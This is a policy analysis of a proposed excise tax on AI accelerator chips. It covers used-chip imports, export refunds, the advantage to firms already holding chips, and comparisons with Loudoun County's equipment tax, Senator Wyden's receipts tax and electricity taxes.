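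Copying the exception for vehicles that were untaxed when new would cause a different problem. Every server installed before 1 July was untaxed when new, so none would have the protection, however small the repair.

A chip excise can avoid most of this by taxing chips and ignoring servers. The tax applies to any new accelerator, whether the buyer puts it in a new server or a ten-year-old one, but never to replacement fans, memory, storage or power supplies. This suits the used trade because, as Philpot notes, old servers often need new memory and storage.

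Most of an accelerator's value lies in the package that joins the processor to its memory. When an accelerator is repaired, the law could treat a new package as a new chip and the replacement of anything else on the board as a repair. Inspectors would then check one serial number instead of a workshop's accounts. A refurbisher might move an old serial number plate onto a new package, but a number that the chip reports electronically is harder to fake.

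Replacements under warranty need an exception, since the owner has already paid tax on the chip that failed. Philpot cites Meta figures showing that GPU failures interrupted a training run on 16,384 H100s 148 times in 54 days. That is about 6% a year, though not every failure necessarily requires a new chip. Without an exception, an owner that replaced 6% of its 100,000 chips each year would pay $24 million a year in tax on the replacements. But an exception might lead owners to report working chips as broken to get new ones untaxed. Requiring the maker to take back and destroy each failed chip, and to replace it only with the same model, would remove most of the gain from false reports.

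### Used chips from countries without the tax

If used imports were exempt, they would undo part of the tax. The old chip from the earlier example is worth $9,000 in a country without the excise and $10,200 in the country with it. An importer could earn up to $1,200 on each chip, less shipping, and would keep importing until the gap closed. Buyers could also take delivery of new chips abroad, run them for a week and bring them home as used.

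The truck excise closes this gap by taxing the first retail sale after importation, so it can apply to a truck that has been driven abroad for years. The chip law should go further and tax chips at import or first use, because a hyperscaler that moves chips home from its own data centre in Ireland doesn't sell them.

The right amount is less obvious. The table shows four ways to tax the old chip that costs $9,000 abroad.

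| Basis of the import tax | Tax due | What the importer can still gain |
|---|---|---|
| Exempt | $0 | $1,200 |
| 10% of the used price | $900 | $300 |
| $400 for each unit of work | $1,200 | Nothing |
| Same sum as a new chip | $4,000 | Nothing; importing loses $2,800 |

A charge based on work exactly matches the advantage the tax gives used chips, because the tax adds $400 to the cost of each unit of work done on new hardware. Officials would have to set rates by model and age and update them at least once a year. Charging 10% of the price comes close and is easier to write into law.

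Importers can easily misstate the price, however. In April 2026, one published source valued an A100 at $2,800 and another at $15,000, so an importer could have argued for a tax of either $280 or $1,500. Customs officers could hardly prove that the lower value was false. A minimum taxable value for each model would limit this underreporting. So would charging the full $4,000 on any chip of a current model, which would also stop importers from avoiding tax by running new chips abroad for a week.

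Chips that return after a repair abroad should be exempt from the tax if the owner has already paid it or installed the chips before it took effect. The owner would register the serial numbers when the chips leave, and officers would check them when the chips return. Without that check, a firm could send out old A100s for repair and bring back newer chips untaxed.

### Refunds when chips leave the country

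A dealer that exports an unused chip should normally get the $4,000 tax back. The truck excise likewise exempts vehicles sold for export. Refusing a refund would make the country a poor place to assemble servers for foreign customers.

Used chips are harder to deal with. If a chip has been used for five years and sells for $9,000, a full refund of $4,000 would equal 44% of its price, and the treasury would lose the tax on the chip's use at home. A firm could also export the old chip, collect the refund, and re-import the chip as used, paying about $900 in tax and keeping $3,100 before shipping costs.

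Without a refund, an owner can get $10,200 for the old chip at home and $9,000 abroad, so a few more old chips would stay in the country. A refund of $1,200, matching the tax still built into the chip's price, would make the two sales equally attractive. But the tax office would need another schedule of rates by age, and it would have to refuse refunds on chips that were never taxed. Most used chips on sale in the first years would fall into that group.

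The cheaper rule is to refund the tax only on unused chips that leave within six months of delivery. The exporter would supply the serial numbers and proof that the chips had entered another country, since a shipping document alone can't show what was in the crate. If a chip came back, the full tax would be due again. The refund should also depend on a valid export licence where the law requires one. Otherwise it could add $4,000 a chip to the profits of smugglers, who can already earn a great deal by getting Nvidia chips into China.

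## Judging whether the tax reaches firms that already own most of the chips

An excise tax on new chips would not apply to the accelerators that the largest companies already run, and it would raise the value of those accelerators by making replacements more expensive. But these companies also buy most of the new chips, so they would pay most of the tax. Whether the tax protects or burdens them depends largely on how quickly taxed chips come to outnumber untaxed ones.

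### Counting the installed base

Chipmakers had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). That total had tripled within the year. Not all of the chips were running, because installation takes time. About 16 million were in use if chips are running three months after their sale, or about 12 million if it takes six months.

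Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71% of the capacity, up from 63% in early 2024. Its quarterly sales figures add up to about 2.5 million H100-equivalents by March 2024, so the stock grew roughly eightfold over the next 21 months. The five companies must have bought about 72% of the capacity added in that time for their share to reach 71%.

Nobody keeps a public register of AI chips, so these numbers come from company accounts. For Nvidia, Epoch AI divides each quarter's revenue among the chip models on sale, then divides each part by an estimated average price. Figures from Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, provide one check on the results. He said the company had shipped three million Blackwell GPUs outside China by October 2025, while Epoch's method gave 2.54 million, about 15% fewer. For the previous generation, which includes the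 H100, Huang's figure was four million and Epoch's method gave 4.3 million.

Dividing the chips among owners takes more guesswork. Nvidia says only that its largest cloud customers bring in about half of its data-centre revenue. Epoch AI splits that half using analysts' reports and the companies' capital spending. It estimates that Microsoft accounted for about 21% of Nvidia's data-centre sales in 2025, Meta 13%, and Amazon and Google 9% each. It counts all the chips that Google and Amazon design as belonging to the company that designed them. Nvidia's chips make up about two thirds of world capacity, so an error of five percentage points in the hyperscalers' share of them would change the 71% estimate by little more than three points. The five companies almost certainly own most of the capacity, though their exact share is uncertain.

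Satellite images and building permits provide a separate but partial check. *US dominates world's largest AI data centers* (Liang, 2026) reports that the 60 or so largest sites account for roughly 27% of deployed capacity, and some of those sites are still under construction.

The ownership figures count each company's chips worldwide, but an excise applies in only one country. The United States could tax more of the market than any other country, because 72% of the AI computing capacity sold since 2022 has ended up there, according to Epoch AI's *AI chips*. A US excise would still not apply to chips that an American hyperscaler installs in Ireland or Malaysia.

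### Owning chips and using them

Some of the best-known AI developers own hardly any chips. The estimates below, for December 2025, come from Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026).

| Developer | Capacity used, in millions of H100-equivalents | 90% range | Where the chips come from |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 | 1.25–2.19 | Rented from cloud companies |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 | 1.01–2.55 | Its parent company |
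| Anthropic | 1.19 | 0.84–1.72 | Rented from cloud companies |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 | 0.61–1.64 | Mostly its parent company |
| SpaceXAI | 0.62 | 0.55–0.70 | Mostly its own |

Together the five developers used about 6.1 million H100-equivalents, somewhere between 38% and 51% of the capacity then in operation. Google owned about five million H100-equivalents, but its AI laboratory used less than a third of them. About half of Google's AI computing goes to its cloud business, and some of the rest runs services such as search and advertising.

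A developer that rents its chips isn't billed for the excise, but it may still pay for it through higher rents. In the earlier used-chip example, the tax raised the cost of work on new hardware by 8%. Rents on both old and new chips could eventually rise by the same percentage. A start-up renting untaxed H100s from 2023 would then pay more, and the chips' owner would keep the extra money.

How soon a company that rents chips pays more because of the tax depends on its contract. OpenAI reportedly rents mostly on long-term contracts, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation*. If those contracts fix the price, OpenAI could keep paying the old rate for years, while a start-up that rents by the month would pay the new rate at its next renewal. OpenAI would then have much of the same protection from the tax as firms that already own their chips.

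Renting has also allowed firms without chips to grow very fast. Josh You reports in *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* that Anthropic spent $433 million on computing in 2023 and nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone. In spring 2026 it agreed to rent all of Colossus 1, a data centre with about 300,000 H100-equivalents, from xAI, one of its competitors. A firm can evidently join the leading developers without first building up a large stock of chips. But it must rent from companies that have one, and an 8% rise in all its rents would cost a firm of Anthropic's size up to $800 million a quarter.

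### How fast the untaxed share shrinks

Let K be the capacity in place when the tax begins, and suppose total capacity grows g-fold every year. After t years the total is K × g^t. Chips from before the tax can supply no more than K of it, so their share is at most

K / (K × g^t) = g^(−t)

The share will usually be a little lower, because some old chips retire.

| Yearly growth in total capacity (g) | Untaxed share after 1 year | After 2 years | After 3 years |
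|---|---|---|---|
| 3.3 | 30% | 9% | 3% |
| 2.5 | 40% | 16% | 6% |
| 2 | 50% | 25% | 13% |
| 1.5 | 67% | 44% | 30% |

The rate of 3.3 is Epoch AI's estimate from January 2026, with a 90% range of 2.7 to 4.1. It is probably too high for a tax that starts in 2027, because it is an average that includes the boom after ChatGPT's release. Epoch AI has since found that the capacity sold each quarter grew about sixfold in 2023 but only about 2.5-fold a year from 2024 onwards. Growth may have slowed further, but the signs are not statistically significant and might only reflect a lull before Nvidia's Rubin chips arrived in volume.

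Both estimates measure growth in sales, but the formula needs growth in the total stock. The two rates converge if sales keep growing steadily. About 13 million of the 20 million H100-equivalents sold by the end of 2025 were sold that year. If sales grow 2.5-fold in 2026, they will reach 33 million and raise the stock to 53 million, 2.7 times the 2025 total. The same sales growth in 2027 would raise the stock to 137 million, a 2.6-fold increase. Jason Li's *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* similarly puts the latest yearly growth in computing capacity at 2.6-fold. Epoch AI expected two- to threefold growth for 2026 as a whole. A rate of 2.5 is therefore the best central value for the tax's first two years.

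Annual sales would only have to stop growing, without falling, for the rate to be about 1.5. If sales stayed at 33 million H100-equivalents a year after 2026, the stock would still rise from 53 million to 87 million in 2027 and 120 million in 2028. Chips from before 2027 would make up 62% of the total after one year and 44% after two, close to the figures in the bottom row of the table.

Chip sales could level off because the chips cost so much. AI capital spending was approaching $1 trillion a year in 2026, and the largest buyers were running out of cash flow to pay for it. Epoch AI argues that leading developers can grow faster than the industry for only a few more years before they use up the capacity that others now have. After that, quadrupling their computing power every year would require capital spending to more than double annually. However, *Is a compute crunch coming?* (Sevilla,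 2026) found that demand for tokens was growing much faster than the supply of computing to produce them, and the new chip factories due in 2027 and 2028 will allow more sales. Sales look unlikely to level off before 2028, but it would not be surprising if they did later in the decade.

The tax itself also slows the shift from untaxed to taxed chips. If capacity grows 2.5-fold in a year and nobody buys early, 40% of it is still untaxed at the end of that year. In the middle forecast for the United States, buyers bring forward 5% of first-year purchases, which raises the untaxed share to 43%. In the high forecast they bring forward about 17%, which raises it to half. Cancelled purchases also raise the untaxed share, so the more the tax slows data-centre construction, the longer the old chips matter. If the tax cut new purchases by 24%, as the European appliance study would imply, total capacity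 would grow only 2.1-fold and the untaxed share would be 47%.

Measuring capacity in H100-equivalents probably overstates the importance of old chips for some work. The unit is based on peak speed at one kind of arithmetic and leaves out memory and the links between chips. Li used a broader measure of how well chips run AI agents and found that capacity for this work grew 4.6-fold in a year. At that rate, old chips could supply at most 22% of this capacity after one year, compared with 38% of capacity measured by arithmetic speed alone.

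### An incumbent and an entrant buy the same fleet

Suppose one firm owns 100 untaxed accelerators on 1 July and another owns none. Both want to end up with the same number. All the chips are identical and cost $40,000 before tax.

| Fleet both firms reach | Tax paid by incumbent | Tax paid by entrant | Incumbent's tax as share of fleet's cost | Entrant's tax as share of fleet's cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
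| 100 | $0 | $400,000 | 0% | 10% |
| 300 | $800,000 | $1.2 million | 6.7% | 10% |
| 900 | $3.2 million | $3.6 million | 8.9% | 10% |

To reach 300 chips, the incumbent buys 200 and pays $4,000 of tax on each. The total, $800,000, is 6.7% of the fleet's pre-tax cost of $12 million. The entrant buys all 300 and pays the full 10%. In general, a firm with A untaxed chips and a final fleet of N pays an average rate of τ × (1 − A/N), where τ is the tax rate.

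The incumbent's advantage is always $400,000, the tax it never paid on its first 100 chips. As both fleets grow, that becomes a smaller share of the total cost. If the incumbent's fleet grows 2.5-fold a year, it reaches 300 chips after about 1.2 years and 900 after 2.4 years. At 1.5-fold growth it takes 2.7 and 5.4 years, and by then most of the original chips would be close to retirement.

For an incumbent that grows as fast as the market, the advantage in percentage points equals the tax rate multiplied by the untaxed share of its chips. After two years, a 10% tax gives it an advantage of 1.6 points if capacity grows 2.5-fold a year and 4.4 points if capacity grows 1.5-fold a year. A 50% tax gives it 8 and 22 points. These figures assume that a unit of capacity costs the same every year, but capacity grows faster than spending because each dollar buys more every year. If spending on chips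 rises by 70% a year, roughly the recent growth in hyperscalers' capital spending, untaxed chips make up 35% of what owners have paid after two years, and a 10% tax gives the incumbent an advantage of 3.5 points.

The firms' budgets give a more practical measure. Without the tax, the entrant could buy 300 chips with $12 million, and the incumbent could reach 300 by spending $8 million. If neither can raise more money after the tax begins, the entrant can afford 272 chips, while the incumbent can add 181 to the 100 it already owns, for a total of 281. The tax leaves the entrant nine chips behind, or about 3%.

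The tax also raises the value of the incumbent's old chips. If they are as good as new, each is worth up to $4,000 more, or up to $400,000 for all 100. This is the same gain as the $400,000 of tax that the incumbent avoided, so the two should not be added together. The firm can sell an old chip at the higher price or use it in place of a taxed one, but it can't do both.

The higher value does affect whether the tax leaves the incumbent better or worse off. Suppose both firms have 300 chips and rents rise just enough to recover $4,000 over a new chip's life. The entrant recovers its $1.2 million in tax from customers. The incumbent earns the same extra $1.2 million but has paid only $800,000 in tax, so it gains $400,000. If rents don't rise at all, the entrant loses $1.2 million and the incumbent loses $800,000. In both cases, the tax leaves the incumbent $400,000 better off relative to the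 entrant.

Old chips with less work left in them give a smaller advantage. The worn chip in the earlier example gained $1,200, so 100 of them would gain $120,000. An entrant could match their remaining work with 30 new chips and would owe $120,000 of tax on those.

An entrant that buys chips later than the incumbent doesn't necessarily pay more for the same capacity, because technical progress can easily offset the tax. According to Epoch AI, AI chips have become about 30% more cost-effective each year. At that rate, capacity that cost the incumbent $40,000 would cost the entrant about $30,800 a year later, or $33,800 with the tax. But the incumbent would also have had a year's use of its chips, which may be worth a great deal while rents are high.

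### Does the tax entrench the largest owners?

Environmental law offers a precedent for a chip excise that leaves out chips already installed, because many pollution rules set stricter standards for new plants than for old ones. In *Vintage-Differentiated Environmental Regulation* (2006), the economist Robert Stavins argued that such rules make owners keep old plants for longer, much as Gruenspecht had shown for cars. He also observed that political pressure tends to favour the owners of existing plants, because everyone can identify them, while future competitors may not exist yet. Hyperscalers would have reason to defend the exemption for old chips even if they opposed the tax, because taxes on new equipment generally make existing equipment more valuable.

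New chips replace old ones faster than new power stations do. In an industry that grows by 3% a year and whose plants last for decades, exempt plants could still supply 74% of output after ten years. Computing capacity is growing 2.5-fold a year, so the exempt chips' share would fall below 74% in about four months. An excise could therefore protect incumbents for a while, but not for as long as pollution rules have protected old plants, unless capacity grew much more slowly.

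Hyperscalers that design their own chips pay much less for the same computing capacity, so they would also owe less under the example tax, which is a percentage of the price. This form of protection is less obvious but would last longer. The table applies the 10% rate to Epoch AI's estimates of 2025 prices.

| Chip | Estimated price | H100-equivalents per chip | Tax per H100-equivalent |
|---|---|---|---|
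| Nvidia B300 | $43,000 | 2.5 | $1,700 |
| Nvidia B200 | $37,000 | 2.5 | $1,460 |
| Amazon Trainium2 | $4,000 | 0.67 | $590 |
| Google TPU v7 | $11,700 | 2.3 | $500 |

Google would pay about a third as much tax on its own chip as a start-up would pay on the same capacity from Nvidia. Part of the difference arises because the start-up's price includes Nvidia's profit margin, which the excise also taxes. Google's price also leaves out much of what it spends on designing the chip. The comparison is approximate because it relies on peak arithmetic speed, but a threefold gap is too large to dismiss. Unlike the advantage from old chips, this gap doesn't shrink as fleets grow. A fixed tax per H100-equivalent would remove it, but officials would have to rate every chip model. Google is also starting to sell its chips to others. Anthropic planned to buy a large number in 2026, according to Epoch AI's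 *AI Chip Owners*.

The opposing view is that a tax on new chips falls mostly on incumbents, because they buy most of the chips. According to Epoch's figures, buyers spent about $104 billion on Nvidia's accelerators in the first nine months of 2025, $9 billion on Google's and $6 billion on Amazon's. If the five hyperscalers bought 55% of the Nvidia chips and all of Google's and Amazon's, they accounted for about 60% of this spending. They would pay about the same share of the example tax, or $2.9 billion of the $4.8 billion expected in the first year. Their share of the tax would be smaller than their 72% share of new capacity because their own chips are cheaper.

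Hyperscalers' share of purchases may change. Nvidia said that customers other than hyperscalers led its growth in the quarter to January 2026, as Epoch AI notes. But Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports that shipments of Google's chips doubled to two million H100-equivalents between the second and third quarters of 2026. If hyperscalers replace Nvidia's chips with their own, they will pay a smaller share of a tax based on price.

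Evidence on how long chips stay at the frontier gives some support to both views. Epoch AI examined when developers last used each chip design to train one of the ten largest AI models at the time. For five designs released since Nvidia's V100, this was a median of 3.9 years after the chip's release, with a range of 2.3 to 4.5 years. Nvidia began shipping the B200 in late 2024, so at the median it would drop out of leading training runs in late 2028. Rubin chips would do so in about 2030. If the example tax began in July 2027, incumbents could keep using untaxed chips for their most demanding work for another one to three years.

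However, those chips would be a shrinking part of what leading models require. The computing power used in the largest training runs has grown four- to fivefold a year, according to Epoch AI. At that rate, a cluster large enough to train a leading model in July 2027 would supply at most a quarter of the computing power needed a year later, and about a sixteenth after two years. An incumbent that wanted to keep its lead would have to buy taxed chips almost immediately. Untaxed chips would stay useful longer for answering users' requests, because an owner can use old chips alongside new ones without connecting them all into one large cluster.

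Start-ups can rent the incumbents' untaxed chips, which weakens the argument that the tax keeps newcomers out. Renting also weakens the argument that the tax falls on incumbents, because a hyperscaler that pays the tax on new chips can pass it on to the start-ups that rent them, and can also charge more for its old chips. Rents, like used-chip prices, might barely respond to the tax until supply catches up with demand, so owners would bear more of the tax at first and customers more of it later.

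Slower growth in chip sales would do the most to strengthen the entrenchment argument. With flat sales, untaxed chips would still make up nearly half the stock after two years, and incumbents would have less need to buy new ones. At the growth rates that seem likely for 2027 and 2028, a 10% excise would give the largest owners a small, temporary advantage from their old chips. They would probably gain more from the lower tax on chips they design themselves.

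### Taxing incumbents without removing their lead

The hyperscalers could pay most of the tax and still own as large a share of the world's computing capacity as before. If they own 71% of the stock and buy 71% of new chips, their share stays at 71% whatever the tax rate. For it to fall to 60% after two years in which the stock grows 2.5-fold each year, their share of purchases would have to drop to 58%. A uniform excise gives no reason for such a shift, because an incumbent and an entrant would both pay $44,000 for the next Nvidia chip. The tax that the incumbent avoided on its old chips doesn't make new ones any cheaper.

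Growth in chip purchases reduces an incumbent's proportional lead more than the tax does. If an incumbent with 100 chips and an entrant with none each buy 200, the incumbent has 1.5 times as many as the entrant. If each buys 800, it has only 1.125 times as many. A tax that leads both firms to buy fewer chips therefore keeps the ratio higher for longer. For a government that wants to slow AI and also weaken the companies that dominate it, these two goals conflict.

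The law could cancel the difference in tax by giving a credit to firms that owned no chips when the excise began. In the two-firm example, a credit for the entrant's first 100 chips would lower its tax to $800,000, the same as the incumbent's. The entrant would still have to spend $4 million more than the incumbent on chips.

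## Taxing the installed base directly

A government could tax the chips that incumbents already own instead of giving newcomers a credit. It could charge a one-time levy, tax the value of equipment every year, or tax data centres' receipts or electricity use.

Suppose a company bought a chip for $40,000 three years before 1 July, so the excise doesn't apply to it. The chip has two of its five working years left and draws 1.5 kilowatts, including cooling. It rents for $2.74 an hour, which is what customers were paying for an H100 in October 2026. At that price it earns about $24,000 a year.

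| Tax on the old chip | Example rate | First year | Both remaining years |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-time levy | $4,000 × share of working life left | $1,600 | $1,600 |
| Annual tax on value | 6.7% of assessed value | $533 | $800 |
| Tax on receipts | 3% | $720 | $1,440 |
| Tax on electricity | 1 cent per kilowatt-hour | $131 | $263 |

The one-time levy comes closest to closing the gap in the excise. The worn chip in the earlier example had 3 of its 10 units of work left, so its owner would owe $1,200, the same amount the excise adds to the chip's price. If purchases had doubled every year before the tax, owners would hold about 1.16 million chips on 1 July and owe about $3.4 billion, compared with the $4.8 billion the excise raises in its first year.

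While chips are scarce, though, used prices might barely rise, and the levy would then take money that owners had not gained. Owners would also have to find the cash all at once, and investors would suspect that the government might do it again, as Korinek and Lockwood warn. With an annual tax, buyers know from the start that they will pay every year.

### Loudoun County's annual tax on computers

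Virginia has no state property tax, but its counties and cities tax business equipment. Loudoun County, near Washington, claims the world's highest concentration of data centres. It taxes business equipment at $4.15 per $100 of assessed value, with no special rate for data centres, according to Compute Law Blog's *Virginia property and equipment tax for AI data centers*.

Loudoun County assesses the equipment at a percentage of its original cost, including freight and installation. The county changed the percentages on 1 January 2026, after consultants compared the old ones with market values. The commissioner's announcement appears in Blue Ridge Leader's *Loudoun Business Tax Assessment Schedule Changes Effective Jan. 1*.

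| Year on the schedule | Share of cost, until 2025 | Share of cost, from 2026 | Tax on a $40,000 chip, from 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 60% | $996 |
| 2 | 40% | 45% | $747 |
| 3 | 30% | 30% | $498 |
| 4 | 20% | 15% | $249 |
| 5 | 10% | 10% | $166 |
| 6 and later | 10% | 5% | $83 |

Over five years the owner pays $2,656, or 6.6% of the chip's cost, which is two thirds of the example excise. Virginia exempts qualifying data centres from sales tax of 5.3% to 6% on their equipment, which saved 56 operators about $1.9 billion in fiscal 2025. The state has in effect given up a flow tax on chips about the same size as the stock tax Loudoun collects.

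Owners must declare by 1 March whatever equipment was in the county on 1 January. A boxed chip counts the same as a working one, so the county doesn't have to decide whether a chip is in service. But a chip that arrives on 2 January isn't taxed until the next year, which gives buyers a reason to delay December deliveries. If an owner leaves equipment off the return, officials can assess back taxes for three years, plus a penalty and interest, according to the Town of Middleburg's *Business Tangible Personal Property Tax*.

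### How much the county collects

Loudoun expected $154.9 million from its tax on business computers in fiscal 2018 and collected $195.2 million, according to Data Center Frontier's *The Data Center Dividend*. More recent totals usually also include the tax on data-centre land and buildings. On that measure, data centres paid $875 million in 2024, according to the advocacy group Independent Women's *Data centers in Loudoun County, VA created significant tax reductions for residents* (2026). *Virginia pushes back on data centers* (Sowers, 2026) reports an expected $1.3 billion for 2026.

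Data centres supply 38% of the county's General Fund revenue from less than 3% of its land, according to *Workloads Watts Where They Land*, a presentation by the county's economic development director (Rizer, 2025). Partly because of this money, the county cut its tax on land and buildings from $1.285 per $100 in fiscal 2012 to $0.805 in fiscal 2026.

Loudoun County's data-centre revenue is hard to predict. The county overestimated it one year, because problems with the electricity grid slowed equipment upgrades, and underestimated it the next, according to Data Center Dynamics' *Virginia's Loudoun County considers revenue stabilization fund*. Bacon's Rebellion's *Loudoun's Golden Goose Lays Fewer Eggs* puts one shortfall at less than 3% of General Fund revenue. In 2023 the county created a reserve to hold 10% of a year's data-centre revenue. The reserve held $80 million by fiscal 2025, according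 to Blue Ridge Leader's *Hemstreet presents proposed budget for FY 2026*.

Upgrades matter so much because of the schedule. If owners buy the same amount every year and retire it after five years, first-year equipment supplies 37.5% of the tax, so a year without purchases would cut revenue by that share. An excise would raise nothing that year, so the annual tax is still much steadier.

### Do higher rates drive data centres away?

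The best evidence comes from neighbouring Prince William County, which raised its rate on computers from $2.15 to $3.70 per $100 in 2024. Data centres kept investing in advanced equipment, according to a revenue report by Prince William County (2025). WTOP's *Prince William County's data center tax revenue jumps nearly 70%* reports that the computer tax they paid rose by $57.5 million in a year, to $123.9 million.

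Those figures imply that data centres paid about $66.4 million in 2023. The higher rate alone would have raised that to $114 million, so the value of their equipment must have grown by about 8%. At the old rate, that growth would have added less than $6 million, whereas the county usually saw yearly increases of $10 million or $20 million. Some owners may have slowed their purchases because of the tax. But electricity shortages could also have slowed them, and smaller rate rises may account for part of the earlier increases.

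Data centres did not leave the county en masse. The county later raised the rate to $4.15 and then $4.50, according to Occoquan District's *Prince William County Fiscal Year 2027 Budget*. Potomac Local reports that the county still projects $549.7 million from data centres and their computers in fiscal 2027, up from about $52 million in fiscal 2020.

Loudoun's tax rate is 17 times the $0.24 charged in parts of south-west Virginia, yet Loudoun has far more data centres. Fast connections and nearby customers apparently matter more than the tax. Rates may matter more when companies are choosing between similar places. Prince William, which shares Loudoun's labour pool and has similar electricity costs, originally created its separate computer rate to attract the internet company AOL, according to Data Center Knowledge's *N. Virginia's Prince William County Approves Data Center Tax Hike*.

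Nobody outside the tax office can check whether the tax leads Loudoun's owners to keep computers longer. The county treats the assessed value of each class of equipment as confidential, according to Loudoun County's *Virginia Freedom of Information Act (FOIA)*.

### Senator Wyden's tax on receipts

A tax on receipts doesn't need a schedule of chip values. In August 2026 the Senate Finance Committee Democratic staff's *Proposal for the Taxation of Data Centers* set out Senator Ron Wyden's plan to tax the gross receipts of American data-centre operators at a "low single-digit rate". The tax would reach the installed base because a server from 2022 also brings in receipts.

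For most operators, the white paper would exempt the share of a data centre's assets, measured by original cost, that went into service before 2024, when the building boom was just starting. In its example, a data centre has $1 million of assets from 2023 and $4 million from 2025, so its tax falls by 20%. At a rate of 3% on receipts of $2 million, the operator would pay $48,000 instead of $60,000.

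The largest operators would pay the full $60,000, whereas a chip excise spares the largest fleets. The white paper doesn't set the size at which a firm loses the exemption.

The exempt share shrinks as an operator expands. If the operator in the example added $5 million of new equipment, the reduction would drop from 20% to 10% for all the site's receipts, so buying new chips would raise the tax on income from old ones.

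Firms that use their own data centres are harder to tax on receipts, because they may have none. Under Virginia's local licence tax on business receipts, a company that runs a data centre only for itself needs no licence for it, although it owes the equipment tax, according to VALTA's guidance for local tax auditors (2023).

Wyden's plan would set a minimum for such firms' receipts by adding part of the cost of buildings and equipment, the year's rent, wages and electricity, and a profit markup. Each firm would pay tax on that minimum or its actual receipts, whichever was higher.

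Suppose a data centre cost $10 billion, a fifth of that counts as a cost each year, annual running costs are $500 million and the markup is 20%. The minimum taxable value is then $3 billion a year. If the owner sells $1 billion of computing to outsiders and uses the rest itself, a 3% tax comes to $90 million, compared with $30 million if only the outside sales were taxed.

The white paper suggests applying the minimum to operators with more than $25 billion of data-centre assets. It would also apply to any data centre that sells over half its services to a customer that spends at least $2 billion a year on such services. Anthropic spends far more than that, so the rule would cover any site it mostly occupied. The minimum would be lower for Google's own chips than for Nvidia's because the calculation starts from the chips' cost.

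On 23 October Wyden released the plan as draft legislation. The Senate Finance Committee's *Amid AI Boom, Wyden Unveils Proposals to Ensure Wage Security* (2026) describes two changes:

- Data centres would also lose research and development tax credits. The white paper had named bonus depreciation, which lets firms deduct the full cost of equipment at once, and two tax breaks for property investors.
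- The excise would fund help for workers. The white paper had asked for comments on how to spend the money.

The announcement still gives no rate, and it doesn't mention the exemption for older assets or the minimum receipts. In the white paper, the loss of tax breaks applied only to new construction, so the excise was the only part that affected chips already running.

Critics object most to taxing receipts instead of profits. If an operator keeps $10 of every $100 it takes in, a 4% tax takes 40% of its profit, and if it keeps only $2, the tax takes 200%. *New Congressional Data Center Tax Proposals Threaten US AI Investment* (Lautz, DiSalvo and Watson, Tax Foundation) gives the same range. The Cato Institute (2026) calculates that with 10% margins and a 3% tax, total tax rates on profit would exceed 100% in four of the 12 jurisdictions it examined. Operators could recover some of the tax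 by charging higher rents, but a small cloud company on fixed-price contracts could not.

### Taxing electricity and other kinds of use

In June 2026 Virginia approved the first statewide American tax on data centres' electricity, as Taylor (2026) reports in *Virginia Approves First Data Center Power Tax but Keeps Billion-Dollar Incentive*. The rate is 1.1 cents per kilowatt-hour for two years, capped at $600 million a year, according to Particle News' *Virginia Democrats strike deal to temporarily tax data center power*. Data centres reach the cap at about 55 billion kilowatt-hours a year, and further use adds nothing to the total tax. TaxProf Blog's *Virginia rewrites its AI data center tax bargain* (2026) describes this mix of untaxed purchases and taxed operation as a model for other states.

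Representative Andrea Salinas has proposed a federal tax of 1 cent per kilowatt-hour on data centres above one megawatt. Leddy reports in *Experts unpack proliferating AI tax proposals* that Salinas expects it to raise $1.76 billion a year. Raising $4,000 from the example chip over five years would take a rate of about 6 cents per kilowatt-hour.

An electricity tax falls more heavily on old chips than an excise does. If a new chip does three times as much work per kilowatt-hour, the owner of an old one pays three times as much tax for the same work. This encourages owners to replace old chips sooner, whereas an excise encourages them to keep old chips longer. The consumer group Public Citizen, in its *Response to Senator Wyden's data center tax proposal* (2026), asks for a tax on data centres' energy use alongside the one on receipts. But an electricity tax also falls on businesses that own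 no accelerators, because a meter reading doesn't show whether the power went to AI work, web hosting or email.

Representative Greg Casar's proposed token tax would also apply regardless of a chip's age. Its rate would depend on the unemployment rate, so a treasury would have to forecast unemployment as well as computing use to predict the revenue.

### Turning the excise into an annual tax

To convert the example tax, add up the shares of cost that the owner pays tax on each year, then divide the excise rate by the total:

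annual rate = τ / (v₁ + v₂ + v₃ + v₄ + v₅)

Here τ is the excise rate and v₁ to v₅ are the assessed values in each year, as shares of cost. Until 2025, the values in Loudoun's schedule fell from 50% to 10% over the five years and totaled 150%. Dividing a 10% excise rate by 150% gives an annual rate of 6.7%.

| Chip's year on the schedule when the tax begins | Tax still to come, as share of cost | Tax on a $40,000 chip |
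|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | $4,000 |
| 2 | 6.7% | $2,667 |
| 3 | 4% | $1,600 |
| 4 | 2% | $800 |
| 5 | 0.7% | $267 |

The tax on a chip entering its fourth year is a fifth of the full amount, although the chip may have two fifths of its working life left. Loudoun's 2026 schedule would favour that chip more. The annual rate would be 6.25%, and the tax would be only 1.6% of the chip's cost.

A new chip incurs $4,000 under either tax, but the annual tax spreads this over five bills. At 8% interest, those bills are worth about $3,630 on the day the first one is due. The government would need an annual rate of 7.4% to raise as much as the excise after accounting for interest.

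The treasury would also have to wait longer for its money. If purchases double every year and reach 1.2 million chips in the first year of the tax, the first annual bill on 1 July would raise about $1.3 billion and the second $2.6 billion, both well below the excise's first-year revenue. But all of the first $1.3 billion would come from chips that the excise would not tax.

Stockpiling would no longer save tax, because owners would owe tax on 1 July even for chips bought in June. Buyers would instead wait until 2 July, as Loudoun's buyers can wait until after New Year. Charging the tax for each month of ownership would remove the gain from waiting.

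An annual tax would discourage new purchases about as much as the excise does, since a buyer still expects to pay 10% of the price.

### What the Constitution allows

Congress can't simply copy Loudoun's tax, because the Constitution requires it to divide "direct" taxes among the states by population. Suppose two states have equal populations, but one has 100,000 AI chips and the other has 1,000. Owners in each state would owe the same total, so the tax per chip would be 100 times as high in the second state.

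The Supreme Court faced this difficulty in *Hylton v. United States* (1796), after Daniel Hylton of Virginia refused to pay a federal tax on carriages. The Court upheld the tax. The justices reasoned that a tax could hardly be "direct" if dividing it among the states by population gave absurd results, and they suggested that the word covered little more than taxes on land and taxes per head. By that reasoning, Congress could also tax chips without dividing the tax this way.

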